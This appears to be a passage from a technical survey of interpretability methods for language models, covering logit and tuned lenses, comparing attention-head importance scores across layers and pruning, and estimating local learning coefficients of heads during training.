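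In one case, the tuned lens and the logit lens give opposite results for early layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four models and concluded that early layers predict common words and later layers refine those predictions. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the first layer's top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. With the logit lens, most of the early layers' top predictions were tokens outside the thousand most common.

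Gupta and colleagues attribute the logit lens result to that lens's failure to decode early layers. However, a tuned lens would also return common words from a layer with no usable information, because the best it could do there is give the model's average prediction for every text, and the top token in that average is a common one. They checked that the tuned lens's average probabilities match the model's, but a lens that ignored its input would also pass this check. In a better test, they retrained the lens with the word "the" counting a thousandth as much as usual, and "the" was still the second most frequent early prediction. This makes a simple training bias less likely, but it doesn't show whether the early predictions come from the activations or from the lens's constant $b_\ell$. Feeding the lens each layer's average activation would show how much of these predictions is independent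 of the text.

Gupta and colleagues' evidence on multiple-choice questions is stronger because it includes an experiment that doesn't use the lens. The tuned lens showed the valid options rising to the top ranks in the first half of the network and the model choosing between them later. To test this, they copied activations from a question about sentiment into the same layer of a run on an A-to-D question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a late layer. The depth at which the answer switched matched the tuned lens's estimate in three models. In Llama 3 8B, the lens's estimate was too late because it ranked words that weren't valid options, such as "neutral", among the top choices.

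The choice of lens can also change which examples seem to need the most depth. Belrose and colleagues defined an example's *prediction depth* as the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing. They expected examples that Pythia 12B had learned later in training to have greater depth. With the tuned lens, the correlation between depth and when an example was learned was positive on all 11 tasks with results. With the logit lens, it was negative on two. On one of those two, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was −0.34 with the logit lens and 0.59 with the tuned lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight tasks and the logit lens on three.

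Some studies found little difference between the logit lens and the tuned lens. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), replacing the logit lens with a tuned one had no significant effect on the depth results, although the check used one random seed and only some of the layers. *LatentLens* (2026) tried both lenses on image tokens in vision-language models. The tuned lens was better for one of four models, by 1.8 points, and worse for the other three.

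The tuned lens imitates the model's final layer, which may be a poor standard. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave models sequences from a random process whose true next-token probabilities are known. Tuned lens predictions from early and middle layers were closer to these probabilities than the models' final outputs were. The paper infers that the models form a nearly optimal prediction early and that later layers move away from it. The lens may instead have improved the predictions, since a simple map that can't reproduce all the quirks of the final output may average some of them out.

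### Final normalization as part of the readout

A readout can create apparent differences between layers even without a fitted map. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (Du and Ma, 2026) found this in the model ELF. Continuous language diffusion models turn random noise into a sequence of vectors in many small steps and then decode the vectors into text. ELF's vectors are in the format of T5, a text encoder from Google, so its decoder can also read T5's layers. In an earlier measurement, the activations from T5's last layer had gone through its final normalization and those from earlier layers had not, which made T5's text appear less readable at layer 5.

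Du and Ma therefore decoded the same activations after different treatments. The table shows the percentage of input tokens that the decoder recovered from 128 texts.

| Treatment | Layer 5 | Last block (6), before final normalization |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.82 | 61.77 |
| One scale factor for the whole text | 64.90 | 27.03 |
| Same RMS for every token | 99.97 | 99.91 |
| T5's final normalization | 100.00 | 100.00 |

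Normalization alone raised recovery by about 21 percentage points at layer 5 and 38 at the last block, so the information was already present. Using a single scale factor for the whole text made recovery worse because tokens differ so much in size. In layer 5, the median RMS of a token was about 66 and the 99th percentile about 1,700, so one factor suits few tokens. Dividing each layer by its overall RMS worked fairly well for noise tolerance but would fail here.

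In GPT-2, applying the final normalization before the readout reversed the apparent effect of the last block on next-token accuracy. Without it, accuracy fell from 20.96% after layer 11 to 12.49% after layer 12. With it, accuracy rose from 32.27% to 38.58%. The reversal must come from steps of the normalization other than rescaling, because GPT-2's output matrix is linear and rescaling a vector never changes which token scores highest. Those steps include the gains and shifts, which training fitted to the last layer. They don't suit every layer, and at layer 5 they lowered accuracy from 11.64% to 7.15%. A comparison between layers therefore needs the same normalization at each, but even that doesn't make the readout equally suitable for all of them.

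### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the *Jacobian lens*, which gives a map for each layer without training the map to match the output. The lens measures how a small change in a layer's activations would change the last layer's residual stream, at the same position and later ones, and averages this effect over a thousand prompts. The researcher applies the resulting matrix $J_\ell$ before the usual normalization and output matrix. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes.

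The matrix comes from the model's own remaining layers, so the lens has less opportunity to learn shortcuts from the text. But it would still be right every time in the example with opposites, because the average effect of the later blocks there is to reverse the sign. Its readouts are also noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a forum post, it scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested.

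### What each lens can compare

We can use the logit lens to compare what the model would predict if it stopped at different layers. If accuracy is 17% after layer 7 and 34% after layer 10, stopping at layer 10 would give twice as many correct predictions. Only high scores are useful for comparing the information in different layers. A high score shows that the layer already contains the prediction in a form the output matrix can use, but a low score can mean either that the information is missing or that the layer represents it in different coordinates.

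Researchers can use the tuned lens to compare how much of the final prediction an affine map can recover from each layer. All layers have the same target, so their order is meaningful if the researchers trained every map equally well. If the map recovers more from a later layer than from an earlier one, this suggests that the blocks between them did something an affine map could not do from the earlier layer. When an affine map can do a step itself, the lens doesn't show where the model does it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) ran both lenses on models of three sizes. It likewise treats them as tests of how accessible a prediction is, and says that they do not by themselves identify the layers that compute it.

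Researchers comparing checkpoints must also choose between using a shared map and training a new one for each checkpoint. Belrose and colleagues applied a tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA 13B, using Vicuna's own output matrix. On one dataset, the lens's predictions diverged from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than those of a lens trained on Vicuna. On another dataset, the difference was not significant. A shared map may therefore be good enough after light fine-tuning, although this is only one pair of models.

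Even a suitable lens may not show which of two models has the stronger quirk. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models the same quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. They then measured how much probability the logit and Jacobian lenses gave to words related to the quirk. The scores still differed substantially between training methods, so a higher score in one model did not mean that it showed the quirk more often.

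## Scoring attention heads in different layers

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 attention heads each. Researchers often rank all 1,024 heads in one list, for example to find unnecessary ones. A single ranking requires a score to mean the same thing in layer 2 as in layer 20. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 12 scores for finding inactive heads and tested each score by removing the heads it identified.

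### Six scores and their per-layer versions

A head's output at token $i$ is

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$. The output can be small because of the weights, the value vectors or the way the two combine, so the six basic scores look at different parts of the formula.

| Score | A head counts as inactive if |
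|---|---|
| Attention to the first token | The average weight on the first token is high |
| Attention entropy | The weights concentrate on a few tokens |
| First value norm | The first token's value vector is short |
| Average value norm | The value vectors are short on average |
| Last output norm | The output at the last token is short |
| Average output norm | The outputs are short on average |

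The first score comes from earlier work on *attention sinks*, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning. The first token of a text is often a sink. If its value vector is close to zero, a head that attends mostly to it has an output close to zero.

The other six scores divide each of these by its average over the heads in the same layer. Without this step, flagging heads with value norms below 1.0 in Llama-3.2-3B would catch nearly every head in the first layer, where 1.0 can be the largest value, and hardly any in the last, where it can be the smallest. However, dividing by the average also hides any change that all heads in a layer share.

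Dividing a head's score by the layer average can change the ranking substantially. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the cutoffs so that each score flagged about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Only 61% of the heads flagged by the per-layer version of first-token attention were also flagged by the raw version.

### Removing the flagged heads

For the check, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the flagged heads' outputs to zero while the model took MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They rescored the heads for every question, so the set they removed could change between questions. They then worked out how many heads they could remove using each score while keeping accuracy within 1% of the intact model's. The table shows the results for five of the 14 models and the average across all 14.

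| Model | Heads removed using first-token attention | Heads removed using the best other score | Best score overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3% | 8.1% | First-token attention |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% | Output norm divided by layer average |
| OLMo-2-7B-DPO | 2.1% | 20.6% | Output norm divided by layer average |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 8.8% | Raw output norm |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% | First-token attention |
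| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% | |

A head's average output norm divided by the average for its layer ranked first for 8 of the 14 models and in the top three for 13. By this test, more than 12% of heads were inactive on average, and first-token attention missed more than half of them.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage, because the 12% figure comes from using whichever of 11 scores worked best for each model on the same questions. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also report results for the layer-normalized output norm alone on three models. Using it, they could remove 8.6% of heads on average, compared with 2.6% using first-token attention, so a large gap remains even with one fixed score.

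Removing heads is a useful check on scores from different layers because it measures every head's effect in the same way. If a cutoff picked out idle heads in one layer and active ones in another, accuracy would soon fall. But a score can do well just by ranking the heads within each layer correctly, so a good result doesn't prove that its values are comparable between layers. Dividing a score by its layer average doesn't always help. In Qwen2.5-3B, 8.8% of heads could be removed using the raw output norm, but only 7.3% using the norm divided by its layer average.

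The share of inactive heads also depends on the benchmark. It averaged 21% on PIQA, which tests reasoning about everyday physical situations, and 14% on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to. A head that is inactive on one benchmark may still be needed for another.

These output norms are measured before the output matrix, where their scale is partly arbitrary. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore repeated the test on three models using the vector each head adds after that matrix. The average share of removable heads fell only slightly, from 8.6% to 8.3%, although it rose for one model and fell for the other two.

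### Why attention weights can mislead

First-token attention did poorly even though attention weights share a scale across heads and layers. A score of 0.8 always means that 80% of the attention goes to the first token. But the same score can still reflect different amounts of the construct, as it can on the five-point scale of the Aggression Questionnaire.

A head's output depends on its value vectors as well as its attention weights. Suppose head A gives 90% of its attention to a first token whose value vector is zero and 10% to a word whose value vector has norm 20, so its output has norm 2. Head B ignores the first token and spreads its attention over words whose value vectors all have norm 0.1 or less, so its output norm is at most 0.1. A score based on first-token attention would classify head A as inactive and head B as active, although head A's output is at least 20 times as large.

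The sink can be a token other than the first. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token, and OLMo-2-7B uses two different tokens. In such models, a head can give little attention to the first token and still send most of its attention to a sink.

The cutoff for first-token attention also changes with the data. To flag 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a cutoff of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA. The cutoffs for the layer-normalized output norm stayed between 0.435 and 0.473 on all three tests. The heads flagged by first-token attention were mostly in later layers on MMLU, including more than 60% of those in layer 23, but many were in early layers on PIQA, including more than half of those in layer 3. A researcher using this score to locate idle heads would get different answers from MMLU and PIQA.

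Other evidence is more favorable to first-token attention. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and found that removing those with high first-token attention made little difference. They then pruned heads from Llama-3.1-8B in order of first-token attention, at a pruning ratio of 25%. Average accuracy on eight tasks fell from 67% to 63%, whereas it fell to 57% and 40% with two criteria based on weights and activations. They did not compare first-token attention with output norms, so their result doesn't contradict that of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues.

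However, Sok and colleagues found that the score was reliable only in deeper layers. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, scores were fairly high, but removing a head sometimes lowered accuracy. The other two models had low scores in their early layers, yet removing a head there had little effect. Removing heads that give the first token the same amount of attention can therefore have different effects at different depths. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that handle several kinds of input, where removing heads with similar sink scores had opposite effects on performance.

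### Estimating importance from gradients

An older approach estimates how much a model's errors depend on each head. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a mask $\xi_h$, which is 1 when the head is present and 0 when it is absent. Their importance score is

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}\left|\mathrm{head}_h^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\,\mathrm{head}_h}\right|,$$

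where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. The second form shows that a head with a small output can still have a high score if the loss is very sensitive to that output. The absolute value keeps texts on which the head helps from cancelling those on which it hurts.

This score is already in the same unit in every layer: change in loss per unit of mask. Michel and colleagues nevertheless followed an earlier recommendation and divided each head's score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer. They then ranked all the heads in the model and removed the lowest-scoring ones first. They could remove about 20% of the heads from a translation model and 40% from BERT without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply after that.

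With this normalization, 16 equally important heads in one layer each score 0.25, regardless of how important the layer is. If one head is far more important than the others in its layer, it scores close to 1 and the others score close to 0. The method therefore tends to remove heads first from layers with uneven scores.

Normalizing scores within each layer erases some real differences between layers. In the translation model, most layers worked almost as well with only their best head. But reducing the last layer that attends to the source sentence to one head lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by more than 13 points from the full model's 36. The raw scores might reflect how much more the model depends on that layer, but normalizing them removes this difference.

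Normalizing the scores within each layer can still help. The gradient describes the effect of a very small change in the mask, but removing a head changes the mask from 1 to 0, so the gradient can misestimate the effect of removal. If this error is larger in some layers than in others, the raw scores aren't comparable across layers, even though they share a unit. Dividing each score by its layer's total corrects the part of the error that all heads in the layer share.

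### Global and layerwise pruning

Researchers who study *pruning*, which makes networks smaller by removing parts of them, have extensively tested two ways to choose those parts. Global pruning applies one cutoff to the whole network, so layers can lose different shares of their parts. Uniform layerwise pruning removes the same share from every layer. Either method can remove every part of a layer.

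Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, explain how this happens with scores that multiply each weight by a gradient. They prove that, in a simple network, the scores in every layer sum to the same total. Suppose that total is 1 and the network has one layer with 100 weights and another with 10,000. The average scores are then 0.01 and 0.0001, and the larger layer's average is lower only because more weights share the total. A cutoff of 0.001 would remove most of the large layer and little of the small one, even though removing either layer would cut the path from input to output.

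Tanaka and colleagues call the loss of a whole layer *layer collapse*. Removing the same share of weights from every layer leads to collapse in the smallest one. If a researcher removes 99% of the weights from each layer, a layer with 10,000 weights keeps 100, while a layer with 100 weights keeps one.

The proof also suggests that pruning in small steps and recalculating the scores after each one can prevent collapse. As the large layer loses weights, those that remain share the same total, so their scores rise. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) cautions that the argument changes for networks with normalization layers and doesn't cover scores based only on the size of the weights. Pruning globally by size can still remove whole layers when very few weights remain.

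Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning*, combine the two approaches. They sort the weights in each layer from smallest to largest and give weight $u$ the score

$$\frac{w_u^2}{\sum_{v \ge u} w_v^2},$$

which compares it with the weights that would remain if all smaller ones were already gone. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 score 1/14, 4/13 and 1. Weights of 10, 20 and 30 in another layer get the same scores, so the scale of a layer doesn't matter. The largest weight in each layer always scores 1, which means that a global cutoff leaves every layer with at least one weight. In tests on image classifiers, this score worked better than either a global cutoff on raw weights or an equal share from each layer.

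Keeping part of every layer makes sense when information can only get through the network by passing through each layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past a block even if the block adds nothing. A method that removes every head from an attention block may therefore have removed a block the model doesn't need.

*Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2023) warns that treating all layers and modules alike can badly harm performance, because the sizes of the scores vary greatly. It therefore standardizes the scores within each layer before comparing layers. *TriSP* (Kara laouar, Bouyahiaoui and Boutorh, 2026) standardizes its scores in the same way, then applies one cutoff to the whole model. It compares this with removing an equal share from every layer of Llama 2 7B, using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text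 better. Up to 30% pruning, the two methods differed in perplexity by at most 0.34. At 50%, perplexity was 27.6 with the single cutoff and 53.5 with equal shares.

If the standardized scores were distributed the same way in every layer, a single cutoff would remove the same share of parts from each. The single cutoff's advantage must therefore come from differences in the shape of the distribution, such as a layer with a few outstanding parts and many weak ones, or from differences between attention and MLP blocks. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because the equal-share method removed the same share from every layer and from both kinds of block.

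In *From Local to Global*, Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025) used a gradient score similar to that of Michel and colleagues. Wang's group normalized the scores separately for attention and MLP blocks before ranking everything together, because the attention scores were often about ten times as large. The table shows the perplexity of Llama 2 7B, which was 12.2 before pruning.

| Share removed | Layerwise pruning | Global pruning, all at once | Global pruning in small steps |
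|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.7 | 17.9 | 17.0 |
| 30% | 35.4 | 27.0 | 24.3 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 53.5 | 34.5 |
| 50% | 81.5 | 159.5 | 64.1 |

The layerwise method used a different score, so its column doesn't isolate the effect of ranking the whole model together. The two global columns use the same kind of score, and with 50% of parts removed, recalculating it after each small step cut perplexity by more than half. A single ranking describes the importance of each part while all the others are still present, so it can be adequate for finding the least important fifth of a model's parts but misleading for larger removals.

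### Checking that contributions add up

If a researcher measures how far each head moves the residual stream along one chosen direction, the contributions add up. Their sum must equal the stream's movement along that direction, which gives a check on their scale. Norms don't add up this way, because two heads that write equally long vectors in opposite directions cancel out.

Reblitz-Richardson used this check in a study of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct that measured how much each component wrote along a direction associated with refusing a request. The contributions of the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the initial token vectors summed to 3.05 times the true value. The study's original rule accepted any sum of at least 0.90 times the true value, so this error passed. The revised rule also rejects sums above 1.10 times the true value.

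The error came from the normalization that OLMo 3 applies to each block's output before adding it to the stream. The calculation had used the heads' outputs without this step. For a given token, the normalization multiplies the block's output $x$ by

$$g = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(x^2) + \varepsilon}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the learned gain for each coordinate and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying each head's output by the same $g$ gives its true contribution. With this correction, the ratio fell from 3.05 to 0.9999. The estimated share from MLP blocks also rose, from 0.23 to 0.38, so the mistake had distorted the relative sizes of the contributions as well as their total.

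An invented example with two layers shows how the ranking of heads can change too. For simplicity, each layer's $g$ is a single number.

| Head | Output along the direction | $g$ | True contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, head A | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, head B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Layer 20, head C | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Layer 20, head D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 9 | | 3.0 |

Head C contributes almost twice as much as head A, but without normalization, head A seems to contribute most and the parts sum to three times the true total. Once the calculation includes $g$, every number measures movement of the residual stream along the same direction, so a contribution of 0.5 means the same in either layer.

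The total can be correct even when individual contributions are wrong, because an overestimate in one layer can cancel an underestimate in another. Comparing the sum of the heads' contributions in each layer with what that attention block added would catch such errors. Researchers who work only with pre-norm models such as Llama and Qwen may never notice the problem, because those models add each block's output to the residual stream unchanged, so the contributions sum to about 1 without a correction.

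The same normalization resets the size of each attention block's combined output in OLMo 2, so a head's effect depends on how large its output is relative to the other heads in its layer. Dividing a head's output norm by the layer average roughly measures this relative size, which may help explain why the layer-normalized output norm was the best score on MMLU for all four OLMo 2 versions tested.

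Even an exact contribution doesn't predict what removing the head would do. In OLMo 3, removing one head changes the size of the block's combined output, which changes $g$ for the other heads in that layer. Later layers may also compensate for the missing head.

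## Following attention heads through training

Researchers also compare an attention head with itself across many checkpoints to find when it starts performing its role. The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) measures how complex the head's weights are and requires no assumptions about what the head does. Other measures track a known behavior, such as how much attention the head gives to the previous token. Estimating the LLC requires choosing several settings, and using the same settings for every head and checkpoint doesn't put the estimates on one scale.

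### What the coefficient measures

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weights give the same function. Take a minimum of the loss, and let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than $t$ above it. The LLC is the rate at which this volume shrinks as $t$ does:

$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}.$$

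This is the number of extra bits needed to specify weights with half the excess loss.

With a single weight $w$ and a loss of $aw^2$, the loss is below $t$ when $w$ is within $\sqrt{t/a}$ of zero. The length of this interval is proportional to $t^{1/2}$, and the exponent, 1/2, is the local learning coefficient (LLC). A loss of $w^4$ gives an LLC of 1/4, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss gives 0. The LLC doesn't depend on $a$, which is why *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) warns that the LLC does not measure curvature. If the loss is quadratic in all $d$ weights of a model, the LLC is $d/2$, the highest possible value.

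Nobody can compute these volumes for a real language model. Researchers instead perturb the weights at random and measure how much the loss $\ell$ rises on average above its value at the original weights $w^*$:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)] - \ell(w^*)\big).$$

They draw the perturbed weights $w$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta\,\ell(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

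The setting $n\beta$ determines how strongly the sampler avoids high-loss weights, and $\gamma$ is the strength of a quadratic penalty that keeps the sampler close to $w^*$. The usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes small steps down the gradient and adds random noise to each, so the step size is a third setting. In the example with one weight and no penalty, the average loss rises by $1/(2n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives the correct value, 1/2.

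*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to single heads. The adapted method perturbs one head's weights and holds all other weights fixed, but still uses the loss of the whole model.

### Sixteen heads in a small transformer

Wang and colleagues studied a transformer with two layers of eight heads, no MLP blocks and about 3 million parameters, across 50,000 training steps. They used the same sampler settings for every estimate: $n\beta = 30$, $\gamma = 200$, a step size of 0.001, and four runs of 200 steps.

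By the end of training, two heads attended mainly to the previous token and one to the current token. Two were *induction heads*, which continue repeated sequences. If the text contains "Dursley" and later "Durs", an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and raises the probability that "ley" comes next. The other 11, which Wang and colleagues call multigram heads, had mostly memorized common word sequences.

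The heads' LLC curves started out similar and then diverged. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves in each layer with a standard clustering algorithm, and the groups largely matched the types of head. They chose the number of groups by eye, and the usual statistics for judging clusters were of little use with only eight curves per layer. But the groups fitted to this model also sorted most heads correctly in three more models trained from different random starting points. In the second layer, heads that had memorized more sequences tended to have a higher final LLC.

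Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that their LLC estimates are accurate, because nobody knows a transformer's true LLC, but they have reason to believe that the estimates rank the heads correctly. The clustering requires even less than a correct ranking. Its match with head types depends mainly on the shapes of the curves, since standardizing the curves beforehand made little difference to the groups.

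### How the penalty affects the estimate

The penalty makes the estimate depend on curvature, which the true LLC ignores. For one weight with a quadratic loss whose second derivative is $H$, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta H}{n\beta H + \gamma}.$$

With Wang and colleagues' settings, this is half the true value when the curvature $H$ is 6.7, and less when it is lower. If the curvature is much lower than 6.7 for most weights, the estimate is roughly proportional to the sum of the second derivatives (the Hessian trace). The heads' final LLC estimates had a similar order to their final Hessian traces.

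Like output norms, curvature depends on the relative scale of a head's value and output matrices, which can change without affecting the function. Multiplying the value matrix by $c$ and dividing the output matrix by $c$ also leaves the true LLC unchanged, because this change of coordinates multiplies $V(t)$ and $V(t/2)$ by the same factor. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) describes a more general version of this symmetry, with any invertible matrix in place of $c$. The penalty, however, is the same for a change of 0.1 in a weight of 4 as in a weight of 0.25.

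Suppose a head has one value weight $v$ and one output weight $o$, and the loss is $(vo - 1)^2$. The table gives the estimates from a quadratic approximation to the loss for three equivalent versions of this head under the same settings.

| $c$ | Value weight | Output weight | True LLC | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

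The estimate more than doubles even though the head's computation is unchanged. Rescaling can therefore reverse the ranking of two heads, and a head's estimate can rise during training because its matrices have become less balanced.

Trained heads may differ much less than this, since heads of one model start out at similar scales and weight decay discourages imbalance. A measure that doesn't depend on how the weights are scaled also supports the order by LLC. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on another text and recorded how much the loss rose. The final order of the heads by this measure was very close to their order by LLC.

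A researcher can test for the problem by rescaling a head's matrices at one checkpoint and repeating the estimate, since any systematic change must come from the estimator. Dividing the penalty on each matrix by the matrix's mean squared entry would remove the dependence on $c$. This per-unit calibration would allow larger perturbations in heads with larger weights.

Comparing one head on two datasets avoids much of the difficulty, because the weights are the same in both measurements. The two induction heads had nearly identical final estimates on general text, but one had a clearly higher estimate on code. Removing that head harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters the most, which supports the conclusion that it had partly specialized in code.

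### Checkpoints that are not at a minimum

The theory defines the LLC at a minimum of the loss, but a model in training is rarely at one. The sampler can find weights with a lower loss nearby, which reduces the estimate and can make it negative. In a direction where the loss has slope $g$ and no curvature, the estimator gives $-(n\beta)^2g^2/\gamma$, which is $-4.5g^2$ with the settings of Wang and colleagues.

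Doubling the penalty strength $\gamma$ halves the error from the slope but increases the dependence on curvature, because the curvature at which a direction counts for half its true value also doubles, from 6.7 to 13.3. The slope is usually steeper early in training, so no single $\gamma$ makes the errors equal at all checkpoints.

Hoogland and colleagues nevertheless got stable estimates throughout training when the penalty was strong enough. A possible explanation comes from *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025), which shows that, under certain assumptions, the estimates are insensitive to weak patterns in the data. An estimate then describes how the model fits a simplified version of the data, and the weights may be close to a minimum of the loss on that version even if they aren't on the full data. The value of $n\beta$ determines how strong a pattern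 must be to affect the estimate, so estimates made with different values can describe different things.

### Choosing the settings

Hoogland and colleagues chose the sampler's settings by trying a grid of values on fully trained models and looking for three kinds of failure. If the gradient term is too large, the estimates diverge. If the step size is too small, they don't settle within a run. If the penalty is too weak, the sampler moves away to weights with a lower loss. Settings that work at the end of training can still fail at earlier checkpoints, so they checked some earlier checkpoints separately.

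The measurements also used the same random noise and the same batches of data at every checkpoint, which makes the curves smoother. This is reasonable for comparing checkpoints, but it means a smooth curve is not evidence of small sampling error.

The settings can also affect when a change seems to happen. Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of the same two-layer model into stages at the points where the whole model's LLC levels off. In one stage, the LLC fell from step 6,500 to step 8,500. Wang and colleagues later repeated the measurement on other datasets, and for some of them the fall ran from about step 5,500 to step 8,000. They think the difference is more likely due to their raising $n\beta$ from 23 to 30 than to the datasets. The stage boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, and how flat a curve must be to count as level.

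Calibrating each checkpoint separately can be worse. Wang and colleagues tried this with another measure of complexity, the number of directions in which the curvature of the loss exceeds a cutoff. A fixed cutoff of 500 gave a curve that barely changed early in training, when curvatures are smaller. A cutoff of 7% of the largest curvature at each checkpoint gave better resolution early on, but it changed the definition of the measure from one checkpoint to the next, so the curve had no clear interpretation. They regard both results as inconclusive.

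Hitchcock and Hoogland tested samplers on deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together and whose true LLC can be calculated. Ordinary SGLD was accurate on average only at step sizes where many of its runs broke down. A version with RMSProp preconditioning, which takes smaller steps for weights with larger gradients, gave accurate values and correctly ranked networks over a wider range of step sizes. The ranking became reliable at smaller steps than the values did, which supports trusting the ranking more than the values.

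They then followed one head of a four-layer transformer through training, using four different sampler step sizes. The preconditioned sampler gave more consistent curves than ordinary SGLD, which Wang and colleagues had used. When the step size was too large, the preconditioned sampler failed outright, whereas SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number.

This benchmark does not settle the problem of scale, because preconditioning changes the steps but not the penalty. The penalty was also extremely weak compared with the loss term in the linear networks, where a direction needed a curvature of only about 0.00001 to count for half its true value. In the study of heads, it needed a curvature of 6.7.

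### Change without a transition

A toy-model experiment from 2026 casts doubt on using changes in the LLC to detect new structure. The network had to compress several features into two dimensions. In about a quarter of 20 runs, the number of dimensions it effectively used jumped from 1.81 to 2.00, and in those runs the LLC was higher at the jump than at random other moments. In the main condition, the features were absent 70% of the time. When they were absent only 30% of the time, there was no such jump, but the LLC changed about three times as much over training.

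The experiment shows that a change in the LLC alone is not enough to conclude that a network is forming a new structure. The factor of three is harder to interpret because features that are present 70% of the time instead of 30% contribute more to the loss, and with fixed settings a larger loss alone can produce larger LLC estimates. The network also learned two features in the condition without a jump. This criticism applies less to Wang and colleagues' conclusions because they checked the LLC curves against the heads' attention patterns and the effects of removing heads.

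### Scores based on attention

The *previous-token score* is the average share of attention that a head gives to the token just before the current one. The *prefix-matching score*, used to find induction heads, is measured on text in which a sequence of random tokens appears twice. It is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. Both scores use only attention weights, so rescaling the value and output matrices doesn't affect them, but they also don't measure how much a head contributes to the output.

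A share of attention has the same unit everywhere, but the share expected by chance depends on the number of tokens. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses 50 random tokens for most models and fewer for models that can only read short texts. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 1.4% with 50 tokens and about 16% with four. Studies also define the score differently. Hoogland and colleagues describe their prefix-matching score as attention to the earlier occurrence of the token, not to the token after it, so scores from the two studies may not be comparable.

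In the two-layer model, the previous-token scores of the relevant heads rose mainly between steps 6,500 and 17,000, and the prefix-matching scores mainly between steps 8,500 and 17,000. This order makes sense because induction heads use information from previous-token heads.

### When the heads appear

Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, is useful for finding out when induction heads form because it includes many checkpoints from early in training. For some other models, the earliest available checkpoint probably comes after these heads have formed. OLMo's, for example, was saved after about 4 billion tokens.

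Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured previous-token attention in four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine training runs of each model that differed only in random seed. In each run, Trott tracked the highest score among all heads, which began to rise between steps 512 and 2,000 of 143,000. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variance. The layer in which the heads appeared was less consistent. When Trott instead used the ratio of previous-token attention to current-token attention, the findings about position changed, but those about timing did not.

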